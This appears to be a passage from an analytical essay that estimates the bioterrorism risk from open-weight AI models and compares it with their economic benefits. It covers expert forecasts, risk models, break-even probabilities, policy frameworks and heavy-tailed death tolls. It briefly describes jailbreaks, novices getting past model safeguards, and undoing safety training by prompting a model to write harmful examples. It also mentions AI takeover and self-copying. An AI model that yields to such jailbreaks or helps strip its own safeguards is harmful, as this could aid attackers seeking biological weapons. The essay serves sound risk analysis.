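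Another of the survey's results suggests that the forecasts are only rough. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. Making live virus is much closer to an actual attack than answering test questions well, yet the forecast for it is slightly lower. Chance could explain such a small difference, but a consistent forecaster should put the influenza scenario clearly higher. The experts seem to have agreed that AI would raise the risk several times over, without distinguishing much between abilities.

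### The estimated effect of safeguards

The experts also estimated how much two measures would reduce the risk in the influenza scenario. The first was a requirement that the most advanced models have closed weights, combined with protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The second was a law in major economies requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they are buying. With both in place, the median forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, which removed about 90 percent of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

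The forecast assumed that developers would stop publishing the weights of their best models. The published summary gives no separate estimate for closed weights, and its list of key findings attributes the fall in risk only to jailbreak protection and DNA screening. A reader of that list could easily conclude that the risk would return almost to its starting point even if developers kept publishing those weights.

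Dividing the 0.85 points among the measures would be difficult in any case, because jailbreak protection and closed weights depend on each other. Jailbreak protection achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable open model, and closed weights achieve little if anyone can jailbreak the closed model. The survey results are therefore consistent with closed weights accounting for anywhere from almost none of the 0.85 points to almost all of them.

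DNA screening works whether the attacker used an open model or a closed one, so better screening reduces the risk that an open release adds.

### A model with six parameters

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) builds its estimate from separate parts so that others can dispute each one, whereas the survey's medians don't show how the experts reached them. The report, from the AI governance research non-profit GovAI, covers only lone attackers, defined as individuals or groups of up to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the survey's threshold.

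The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given education and enough money to buy the equipment, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 dollars.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as DNA screening and the police.
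- R is the yearly chance that such a person would try, which means spending at least a month on it.
- E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, put at 20 percent.
- D is the number of deaths if it does, put at 2.5 million.

Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups. Where the table gives two values, the second applies once AI has reached a specified level of ability. The last row is the product of the four quantities.

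| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |
| Yearly chance of a successful attacker | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The last row adds up to 0.8 percent without the new AI abilities and 5.7 percent with them. Multiplying these totals by E gives yearly chances of an epidemic of 0.16 and 1.1 percent. Righetti's simulations, which vary all the inputs at once, give 0.15 and 1.05 percent, with 90 percent ranges of 0.02 to 1.4 percent and 0.15 to 12.75 percent.

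Without the new AI abilities, PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With those abilities, science and engineering graduates account for about 60 percent. The model therefore predicts that AI would add danger mainly by helping people who could not have succeeded on their own.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti counted American degrees, adjusted for age, wealth and outdated skills, and scaled the result up to the world.

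The share of graduates who could make a virus depends on how long they keep trying. Using terrorist cases and the expert survey, Righetti estimates that the number still working roughly halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. Most of the graduates who could succeed without AI are among the few who would persist for at least a year. To raise the success rate much, AI would have to make people competent within three to six months, before most of them give up.

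For the obstacles outside the laboratory, Righetti compared several records of crime and terrorism. In one database, 10 of 48 lone individuals who tried to obtain a biological agent succeeded. Righetti chose a higher rate of 50 percent for non-experts in the text, because people able to make a virus are probably more capable than most criminals, but the results tables use 26 percent. With 50 percent, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 2 percent a year. The tables also mislabel this row as the share of attackers who are caught, when it is the share who succeed according to the text.

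The 20 percent chance of an epidemic is itself a product of guesses. Righetti puts the chance that any published virus design could cause an epidemic at 40 percent, the chance that an attacker would choose a suitable one at 50 percent, and the chance that it would then spread at 80 percent. These multiply to 16 percent. Survey respondents split into two camps on whether a suitable design exists. The average fits neither camp, because E should be 40 percent (50 percent times 80 percent) for someone who is sure that one exists and zero for someone who is sure that none does.

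### What the AI scenario assumes

The second set of values applies if AI passes two tests. First, in a three-month randomised trial, models would have to help an extra 10 of every 100 science and engineering graduates make a virus about as complex as influenza. Hong's trial of mid-2025 models found no sign of an effect that large. Second, a panel of security experts would have to rate attack plans made with AI at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams using only the internet scored 3.5.

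The trial would measure only one of the inputs that change. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1 to 11 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, increases the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16 to about 0.47 percent, which is only a third of the total rise. The rest comes from assuming that AI also helps PhDs and people without science degrees, and that twice as many non-experts try once they expect to succeed. Removing only the assumption about extra attempts lowers the final figure from 1.1 to 0.7 percent.

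These assumptions are reasonable, since a model that can teach graduates would presumably help others too. But someone could accept every laboratory result and still reject most of the estimated increase.

In a more severe scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find viruses likely to spread. Righetti raises E to 30 percent and the death toll to 10 million, and estimates a 1.3 percent yearly chance of an epidemic and 52,000 deaths a year.

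### Medians reported as expected deaths

Righetti reports that in the main scenario, the new abilities raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both figures are lower than the result of multiplying the stated probability by the stated death toll. With the new abilities, a 1.05 percent chance of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 expected deaths. Without them, the same calculation gives 3,750.

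The reported totals are lower because they are medians. The report labels the central estimates in its main chart as 50th percentiles and calls the 2,000 a median. The toll of 2.5 million, however, is a mean. Righetti gives it a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The model uses a lognormal distribution for deaths, and one with that range has a median of only 1 million. Multiplying that median by 1.05 percent gives 10,500, which is much closer to the reported 14,000.

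"Expected deaths" usually refers to a mean, and the net value formula also requires one, so 14,000 is too low for this purpose. Even 26,000 is probably too low, because it multiplies a mean toll by a median probability, and rare, very bad outcomes raise the mean of the product further.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at 8.75 million dollars each, or about 100 billion dollars a year. At 1 to 10 million dollars per statistical life, the loss is 12 to 120 billion. Multiplying out the stated inputs gives 22,500 additional deaths instead of 12,000, which raises the loss to roughly 22 to 225 billion.

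GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web page that summarises the report, has different figures: a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, about 10,000 expected deaths a year, and $120 billion in damage. The full report's figures are preferable because it shows how they were calculated.

### The eleven reviewers

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and entered their own values. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, and asked all eleven reviewers to spend about five hours on the task. They could also override the model's result with an overall judgement. The table compares their median estimates with the other estimates.

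| Source | Epidemics counted | Yearly chance, without → with the AI ability | Deaths per year, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% → 1.5% | Not estimated |
| Righetti | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
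| The six expert reviewers | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths a year, half as many as Righetti estimates. The experts' medians imply only 2,000, valued at $2 billion to $20 billion. Subtracting one median from another is a crude way to measure an increase, especially with six people, but the experts clearly expected AI to have a smaller effect. They thought it would raise the number of people able to make a virus from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with a rise from 89,000 to 981,000 in the main model.

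Righetti emphasises that the groups' estimates broadly agree. Their differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the reviewers' combined range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from 550 to 250,000 a year. But the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before choosing their own, which probably pulled their answers closer to his. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

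The survey isn't fully independent of the model either, so the similarity of their results only modestly supports each one. Righetti used the survey's answers to help set several of the model's inputs, and the institute picked the five superforecasters from those who had done well in the survey. The two results also describe different events, since the survey includes accidents, states and organised groups but leaves out smaller epidemics.

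### Would anyone try?

The most serious objection to these estimates is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. A review that Righetti cites counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Most terrorists want attention or a political result, which they can get with far less work by using bombs and guns. A contagious disease could also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

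The model's rates already make such attackers extremely rare, so the objection matters only if those rates are still too high, which they may well be. Multiplying A by R across the three groups gives about 2.6 people a year who spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon, before any help from AI. One database that Righetti consulted lists 13 cases of people pursuing any biological agent between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. The model's rates can therefore be right only if most attempts never become public.

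The public record may leave out some plots. It contains about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it there. Police do not have to report every plot they stop, and only governments have the records to check. A ricin plot is also much easier to carry out than an engineered epidemic.

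An appendix to Righetti's report estimates a much lower rate, about one person in a billion each year, with a range from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. The main model's rate for science and engineering graduates, 1 in 33 million, is above that range. If everyone without a PhD has the appendix's rate and AI doubles it, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.12 to 0.28 percent. That increase is a sixth as large as in the main model, but at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic it would still add about 4,000 expected deaths a year.

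Reviewers disagreed about whether AI would lead more people to try. Three left R unchanged or saw little basis for raising it, while others expected the largest increase among science and engineering graduates. The disagreement matters because more attempts would multiply the effect of greater skill. Righetti calculates that the total would stay below 10,000 deaths a year if only these graduates' success rate rose, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rose, to one per million. If both rose, the total would exceed 100,000.

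### Skills that are hard to write down

Making a virus also requires tacit skill, which people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. Some of the biologists Righetti interviewed said new students need months to carry out a procedure, even with a supervisor. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction but failed to make working biological weapons and turned to nerve gas.

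Other interviewees thought this barrier was falling. Many of the best-known examples of tacit skill date from the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers have since simplified the procedures and posted videos of them. AI models can also answer questions that virologists wrote to test knowledge they thought came only from laboratory experience. People also differ in talent, so the average student's progress may be a poor guide to the progress of the few who would succeed.

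The objection applies most strongly when the AI scenario is treated as a description of present models. If AI raised the graduates' success rate from 1 percent to 2 percent instead of to 11 percent, and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 0.16 to 0.19 percent. A trial that could reliably detect a gain of 10 percentage points would therefore narrow the estimate considerably, though it would not measure how many people would try.

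### The forecasters' mistake about timing

Most of the experts and superforecasters expected models to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But one model had matched the virologists by April 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Forecasters can misjudge when AI will reach a capability and still be right about how much harm would follow. If their conditional forecasts are sound, the timing error means only that the higher risk arrived sooner than expected.

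The experts in this survey underestimated how soon models would do well on a test, whereas forecasters in Hong's trial overestimated how well people would do in the laboratory with a model's help. More worryingly, both errors could come from assuming that test scores and practical ability rise together more closely than they do. The forecast of 1.5 percent relies on that assumption, because it is an estimate of real-world danger based on a test score. This is a reason to give more weight to scenarios based on what people can do in a laboratory, such as Righetti's.

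### What share comes from open weights?

None of these estimates gives the added probability of catastrophe from publishing weights. Righetti compares a world in which AI has certain abilities with one in which it does not, before anyone adds safeguards. Estimating the effect of open weights requires comparing a world where people can download models that have those abilities to one where developers control all access to them.

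The table shows how the result depends on the share of AI's added risk that would disappear if no open-weight model had these abilities. The shares are hypothetical.

| Share due to open weights | Added yearly chance of an epidemic | Added deaths per year, from Righetti's medians | Added deaths per year, from the reviewers' medians | Cost per year, from Righetti's medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 points | 1,200 | 600 | $1.2–12 billion |
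| 50% | 0.45 points | 6,000 | 3,000 | $6–60 billion |
| 90% | 0.81 points | 10,800 | 5,400 | $10.8–108 billion |

Open-weight models would account for a small share of the risk if attackers could get the same help from closed models, as Zhang's study suggested they could at the time. The share would be larger if developers of closed models had since learned to block requests for that help reliably, because attackers would then have more reason to use open models. Better safeguards on closed models therefore reduce the total risk but increase the share due to open weights.

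The table applies to all open-weight models combined. A single release could add nearly the full amount only if it were the first to give novices substantial help in the laboratory.

The risk model covers only lone attackers, but an organised group or a state could also download an open-weight model and adapt it in secret on its own computers. Righetti regards the estimate as closer to a lower limit on the biological risk from AI with these abilities, because it omits such attackers and other weapons. However, many of these groups and states already have skilled staff, and a state with a capable AI industry would not need someone else's weights. The risk that open models add through these attackers could therefore be much smaller than the total danger the attackers pose.

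## Attempts to put both sides in one calculation

Few people have published figures for both the harm and the benefit of open-weight models in one place, and governments and developers have mostly avoided doing so. Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) is an exception. It estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, a loss larger than any economic benefit measured so far. On the available forecasts, the loss exceeds what open models save their users today unless open weights account for only a small part of the danger from AI. Larger estimates of the benefit can reverse that result.

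### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Greenblatt started from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction, and was mainly worried about biological weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies' models to reach the same level soon, and asked what would happen if developers published the weights of such models.

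He compares open release with a world in which models this capable exist only as closed services, with good safeguards against helping anyone make a biological weapon. He thinks open release would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he estimates killed around 30 million people.

He values each life at 1 to 10 million dollars, a range meant to include a pandemic's wider economic damage. This puts the yearly loss at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. To offset it, openness would have to add 0.1 to 1 percent to a world economy of roughly 100 trillion dollars, beyond what the same models would add as closed services, and he doubts that it does.

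The price data support his doubt. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models save their current users at most $1.23 billion a year. Even the $24.8 billion that buyers could have saved by switching is a quarter of the low end of his range. These estimates omit many benefits that have no market price, so the true benefit could be several times larger. But they cover every open model, whereas his question concerns only those that could substantially help an amateur. People who use weaker open models would lose nothing, because those models would stay available.

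Two of his assumptions increase the estimated harm. The first is that closed models' safeguards work. Most novices in Zhang's study had little trouble getting past the safeguards they met, and if safeguards prevented only half of the deaths, publication would add 50,000 deaths a year instead of 100,000. The second is that the model has the dangerous ability. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that thorough testing would place OpenAI's o3 above the level at which companies' own policies call for stronger protection. If an open model had the same chance of being dangerous, the expected toll would be 35,000 deaths a year, valued at $35 billion to $350 billion.

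### The total is larger than its stated parts

Greenblatt puts the added chance of a COVID-like pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But 0.1 percent of 30 million is 30,000 deaths, less than a third of his total. There are several ways to reach 100,000:

- The added chance could be 0.33 percent a year, with a toll of 30 million.
- The added chance could be 0.1 percent, with an average toll of 100 million.
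- A 0.15 percent chance of 30 million deaths gives 45,000, and a further 1 in 10,000 chance of 550 million deaths gives the other 55,000.

Greenblatt probably means something like the last version. He stresses that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. He doesn't give a probability for an extremely deadly pandemic or for copycat attacks, so readers cannot check how much these add to the cost. Without them, the cost is roughly $30 billion to $300 billion a year, and the low end is not far above the $24.8 billion in potential savings.

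Greenblatt's estimate also implies much deadlier attacks than Righetti's model does. In Righetti's model, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, up to nine times Greenblatt's figure, but most of those epidemics are far smaller than COVID-19. Under Righetti's range of death tolls, fewer than 1 in 100 would kill more than 30 million people. AI therefore adds about 0.007 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale, roughly a fifteenth of what Greenblatt assumes. They disagree mainly about how often an engineered outbreak would spread around the world, which laboratory trials with novices cannot measure.

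### Few attackers and many natural epidemics

The objection that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic applies to this estimate too. Greenblatt accepts that his figure depends heavily on how many people are willing and at least slightly competent. But one serious attempt every three years, with a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 30 million, is enough for 100,000 expected deaths a year.

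With one attempt every 30 years, however, deaths would average 10,000 a year, valued at 10 to 100 billion dollars. The potential savings from open models would fall within that range, so whether the benefits outweigh the risk would depend on the value placed on a life.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on the essay, compared the estimate with the historical toll of epidemics. He calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At that rate, the expected toll for the 2025 population is 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4.2 percent. Grilo said he had little idea whether that was too low or too high.

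The comparison makes the estimate look less extreme, since the estimate does not require engineered pandemics to become nearly as deadly as natural ones. It is little help in deciding whether to publish, because a hundred thousand deaths are equally bad whether epidemics already kill 2 million people a year or none. That decision depends on what the world gets in return. Better vaccines or surveillance could save as many people by cutting the existing toll by 4 percent, but governments could do that without anyone publishing a dangerous model.

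Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates, based on expert surveys, that were not yet public. Righetti and the reviewers have since estimated the yearly toll from lone attackers at 8,000 to 14,000. Those figures are medians, so the gap between them and 100,000 is smaller than it looks.

Some of the harm is also avoidable without closing the weights. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, because an attacker would have to put the knowledge back. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability. If both guesses are right and the effects multiply, fewer than 25,000 of the 100,000 deaths would remain, and the cost of those deaths would be below $25 billion to $250 billion a year.

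### Why he would not oppose publication

Despite the death toll, Greenblatt thinks publishing such models probably does more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to make later, far more powerful AI safer, and because more people would see what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expects takeover and other AI disasters to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average. That is 1.6 billion expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, so a year of open releases would have to lower the figure by only 1 part in 16,000 to make up for 100,000 deaths. He does not estimate the reduction, and he accepts that open weights could also raise expected deaths by helping outsiders build more powerful AI. An increase of the same size would double the loss. He does not campaign for publication, and he would see much less benefit in it if AI companies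 gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

### How likely would a catastrophe have to be?

The formula for net value also works in reverse. Setting it to zero gives the break-even probability, the added yearly chance of catastrophe at which expected harm equals benefit:

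Δp = B ÷ (D × v)

The table uses a value of 10 million dollars per life. The first row is close to what open models save now, and the second is what they could save. The third and fourth rows are the two ends of the range of benefits that Greenblatt says openness would need. The last row gives the forecast that best fits each death toll.

| Yearly benefit | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 30 million deaths |
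|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.0003% |
| $24.8 billion | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Forecast added chance | 1.2% (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.9% (Righetti) | Somewhat over 0.1% (Greenblatt) |

For epidemics that kill 100,000 people, the forecast exceeds the break-even probability only when the benefit is $1 billion. For 2.5 million and 30 million deaths, it exceeds the break-even probability in the first three rows and is below it in the fourth. The first column is biased in favor of open models, because the institute's survey counted only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. If Greenblatt's full total of 100,000 expected deaths is right, the loss at $10 million per life is $1 trillion, which equals the benefit in the last row.

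Valuing a life at $1 million makes every entry ten times larger. The forecasts then exceed four cells instead of seven. These are the cells in the top row and the cell for 30 million deaths in the $24.8 billion row. Righetti's 0.9 percent is just below the 1 percent needed to outweigh $24.8 billion.

The first two forecasts describe the effect of AI as a whole. With a life valued at $10 million (the middle column), open weights would have to account for 0.4 percent of AI's added risk for their expected harm to outweigh a benefit of $1 billion. The share would have to be 11 percent to outweigh $24.8 billion and 44 percent to outweigh $100 billion. The reviewers of Righetti's model expected a smaller rise in risk, about half a percentage point, which increases the shares to 0.8, 20 and 80 percent.

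So the case against open models with these abilities is strong if the benefit is near what users save today. If the benefit is in the tens of billions, the case depends on a share that nobody has measured. The forecasts also assume that AI can give novices substantial help in the laboratory, which Hong's trial did not find in mid-2025 models. For models that cannot give that help, the added chance could be close to zero, and even the smallest benefit in the table might justify publishing them.

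The table compares one year's benefit with one year's risk, which suits a lasting policy on open weights better than a single release. A model loses most of its commercial value once better ones appear, but it can still help someone make a virus. If a model produces $24.8 billion of benefit in its first year and none afterwards, but stays dangerous for five years, the break-even probability of a catastrophe that kills 2.5 million people falls from 0.1 to 0.02 percent a year. The later years matter less if newer open models would help attackers anyway, or if defences improve.

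### A multiplier for open weights

A more systematic way to isolate the effect of open weights comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want AI companies to share minimum danger thresholds that outsiders can check. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm of each success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They add up the results and multiply by a number that depends on how people get access to the model:

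harm under a release method = s × harm under public API access

A model that anyone can use through an API has an s of 1. Restricting access to approved customers lowers it, and publishing the weights can raise it above 1. If misuse of the hosted version would cause 10 billion dollars of harm a year and s were 3 for open weights, publishing the weights would add another 20 billion a year.

The break-even table lacks this number, and Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest for this part of the model. They applied the method to cyberattacks, where worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year by one recent estimate, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even there, they describe their own inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the public evidence could not support a numerical threshold.

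Their formula has no term for benefits. They use expected harm to help decide where to set a danger threshold, and say that it does not settle whether to release a model.

### American policy since 2024

In July 2024, the US government agency NTIA published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which listed effects on public safety, geopolitics, society, competition and research but did not add them up. The agency wrote that even with a perfect forecast of what models would be able to do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult."

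The NTIA report recommended that the government monitor the risks and look for early signs of what open models may soon make possible. One obvious sign is what the best closed models can already do, since open models tend to catch up after a lag, and that lag is the government's warning time. One organisation that commented to NTIA put the lag at around a year and a half, and another put it at six months to a year. Estimates from 2026 are mostly four to seven months, so a government that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous ability now has less time to act.

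President Trump revoked the executive order behind the review in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models that July. The government has continued some of the monitoring. CAISI, for example, compared GLM-5.2, an open model, with the best closed ones, but its tests measured ability and did not estimate the expected harm or the benefit. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says the United States still lacks a comprehensive federal system requiring review before release, outside audits or security standards for model weights.

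California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act go further, requiring companies to address catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise these as risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. This definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, even though a 1 in 100 chance of 60 deaths is a much stronger reason to withhold a model than a 1 in 10 million chance.

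### The scientific report's condition

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. This is hard to dispute, because a model that cannot do much harm needs only a small benefit to justify publication, but the claim does not settle what to do about models that might be dangerous.

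In their framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues cite the same passage as saying that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk, but omit its restriction to models too weak to be dangerous. Their framework is about the most capable open-weight models, to which the original judgement may not apply.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for not going further. Estimating how a release will change the risk is complex and depends on circumstances such as which other models and tools are available. Their report is also a scientific synthesis, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. They do say that developers should not publish weights without first evaluating the risks, including what bad actors could do by retraining the model.

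### Green, yellow and red zones

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when scientists have not reached a conclusion. Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, they consider four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement and give no units for any of the four factors.

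The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone retrains the model to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer a hosted service while evaluating publication |
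| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example for biological threats | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

Open models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone, because publication removes most of the controls that could reduce the risk there. The remaining risk depends largely on how well the model's safety training withstands attempts to undo it. An attacker may not need to find harmful examples to undo that training, because the model can be prompted to write them. Tse and colleagues therefore tell developers to treat their risk estimates as more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, and to set lower limits on the abilities of the models they publish.

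They also want developers to review those limits as capabilities rise, because small increases in risk accumulate. If a developer moves an already published model into the red zone, hosting sites and other defenders have to limit the damage.

Benefits have a smaller role than the framework's introduction suggests. It lists four kinds (outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and dispersal of power), and in the evaluation step developers are supposed to weigh the added benefit against the added risk. But a model's zone depends only on its risk, so a red-zone model worth $1 billion a year gets the same treatment as one worth $1 trillion, although their break-even probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, and they do not say how much benefit would justify a given risk.

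The framework also leaves out loss of control, the consideration that decides Greenblatt's verdict. Tse and colleagues do not list it as a risk because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They count help for safety research as a benefit but do not estimate its size.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis, then switches even more openly to a fixed limit. It says that publishing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, and it proposes an international ban on publishing models that match expert virologists. The biology results for o3 and the altered gpt-oss suggest that open models may already have reached this limit if it is defined by a test score. The evidence that any open model has reached it is much weaker if the limit requires practical help in a laboratory.

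### What a missing total hides

There are good reasons not to combine benefits and risks in one total. The inputs are poor, and a total looks more exact than they are. Greenblatt's 100,000 does not follow from the two numbers given with it, and a different reading of one market survey cuts the $24.8 billion to about $6.7 billion. A developer that wants to publish could also choose a high benefit and a low probability of catastrophe, and nobody could prove it wrong. A red line for a tested ability is harder to evade. Staff can also apply it this month, while better estimates of how many people would attempt an attack might take years.

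Companies probably also have less admirable reasons not to publish such estimates. If a developer published an estimate of how many deaths a release would cause, it would be giving evidence to critics and perhaps to a court, even if the estimate was an average and the most likely number of deaths was zero.

Without a total, though, it is hard to tell whether a limit is too strict or too loose. Words such as "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" can mean a 1 in 1,000 chance to one developer and 1 in a million to another. Under such limits, a developer that suspends a release also does not have to estimate what users and researchers lose. *Beyond the Binary* argues for openness based on demonstrated safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but how much proof is reasonable depends on what people lose while they wait.

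A developer that weighs the costs and benefits of publishing a model relies on some assumption about the probability of catastrophe, even if it never states one. Suppose the model would be worth 1 billion dollars a year to its users, and the feared epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. At 10 million dollars per life, the benefits outweigh the expected harm only if publication adds less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of that epidemic each year. A developer that publishes is acting as if the chance is below that threshold, and one that withholds the model is acting as if it is above. If developers wrote down their estimates, virologists and counterterrorism officials could at least tell them whether those estimates were plausible.

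## How far the heavy tail decides the answer

The break-even calculations assumed a single death toll for each kind of epidemic. Actual tolls vary enormously, and their average depends on how quickly epidemics become rarer as they get larger. For the same forecast chance of an epidemic, different assumptions about its size change expected deaths by a factor of about 100. That can change whether the benefit of open models exceeds the expected harm when the benefit is tens of billions of dollars a year. It matters less when the benefit is close to the roughly $1 billion a year that users save today.

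### One forecast, a hundredfold range

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI raised the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points. Turning this into expected deaths requires an assumption about how far above 100,000 the tolls go. A common choice is a power law:

chance that the epidemic kills more than x people = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest toll that counts, 100,000, and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Doubling the toll makes it 2.8 times rarer if the exponent is 1.5, but only 1.4 times rarer if the exponent is 0.5.

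With an exponent of 1.5, the calculation takes two steps:

1. The average toll is m × α ÷ (α − 1), or 100,000 × 3 = 300,000.
2. Multiplying by the added chance of 1.2 percent gives 3,600 expected deaths a year.

With an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite, because larger tolls become rarer too slowly to offset their size. But no epidemic can kill more than the 8 billion people alive. The calculation for an exponent of 0.5 therefore excludes larger tolls and spreads their probability, about 0.35 percent, over the rest:

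1. The average toll is √(100,000 × 8 billion), or about 28.3 million.
2. Multiplying by 1.2 percent gives about 340,000 expected deaths a year.

The table applies the same cap throughout.

| Tail exponent | Median toll | Average toll | Chance that the toll exceeds 100 million | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 160,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 3,600 |
| 1.0 | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 14,000 |
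| 0.7 | 270,000 | 6.7 million | 1 in 130 | 80,000 |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 28 million | 1 in 35 | 340,000 |

If a statistical life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the loss is $3.6 billion to $36 billion a year in the top row and $340 billion to $3.4 trillion in the bottom row. With an exponent of 0.5, about 65 percent of expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than a billion people, although fewer than 1 in 100 epidemics are that large. With an exponent of 1.5, less than 1 percent of them do.

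### Why medians hide the tail

The median tolls in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.5, but the averages differ by a factor of 94. A forecaster who reports only the median toll therefore leaves out most of what determines expected deaths.

The same problem arises with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. Its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For example, a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year is narrower than the combined range from the reviewers of Righetti's risk model. The logarithm of 305,000 ÷ 1,200 is 5.54, and a 90 percent range spans 3.29 standard deviations, so σ is 1.68. The median is about 19,000 and the mean is about 79,000, roughly four times the median.

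If the reviewers' range of 550 to 250,000 is also a 90 percent range, their mean would be nearly six times their median of 8,000 deaths a year. That mean, about 45,000, would be much closer to Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000.

Taking the median of several experts' answers can hide even more. Suppose five experts expect 1,000, 2,000, 8,000, 50,000 and 1 million deaths a year. The median is 8,000 and the mean is about 212,000. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but nearly all of it comes from one expert's answer. The median protects against a single careless answer, but it also ignores a single well-founded warning. Asking the outlier for reasons is probably more useful than choosing between the two averages.

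### The sizes of past epidemics

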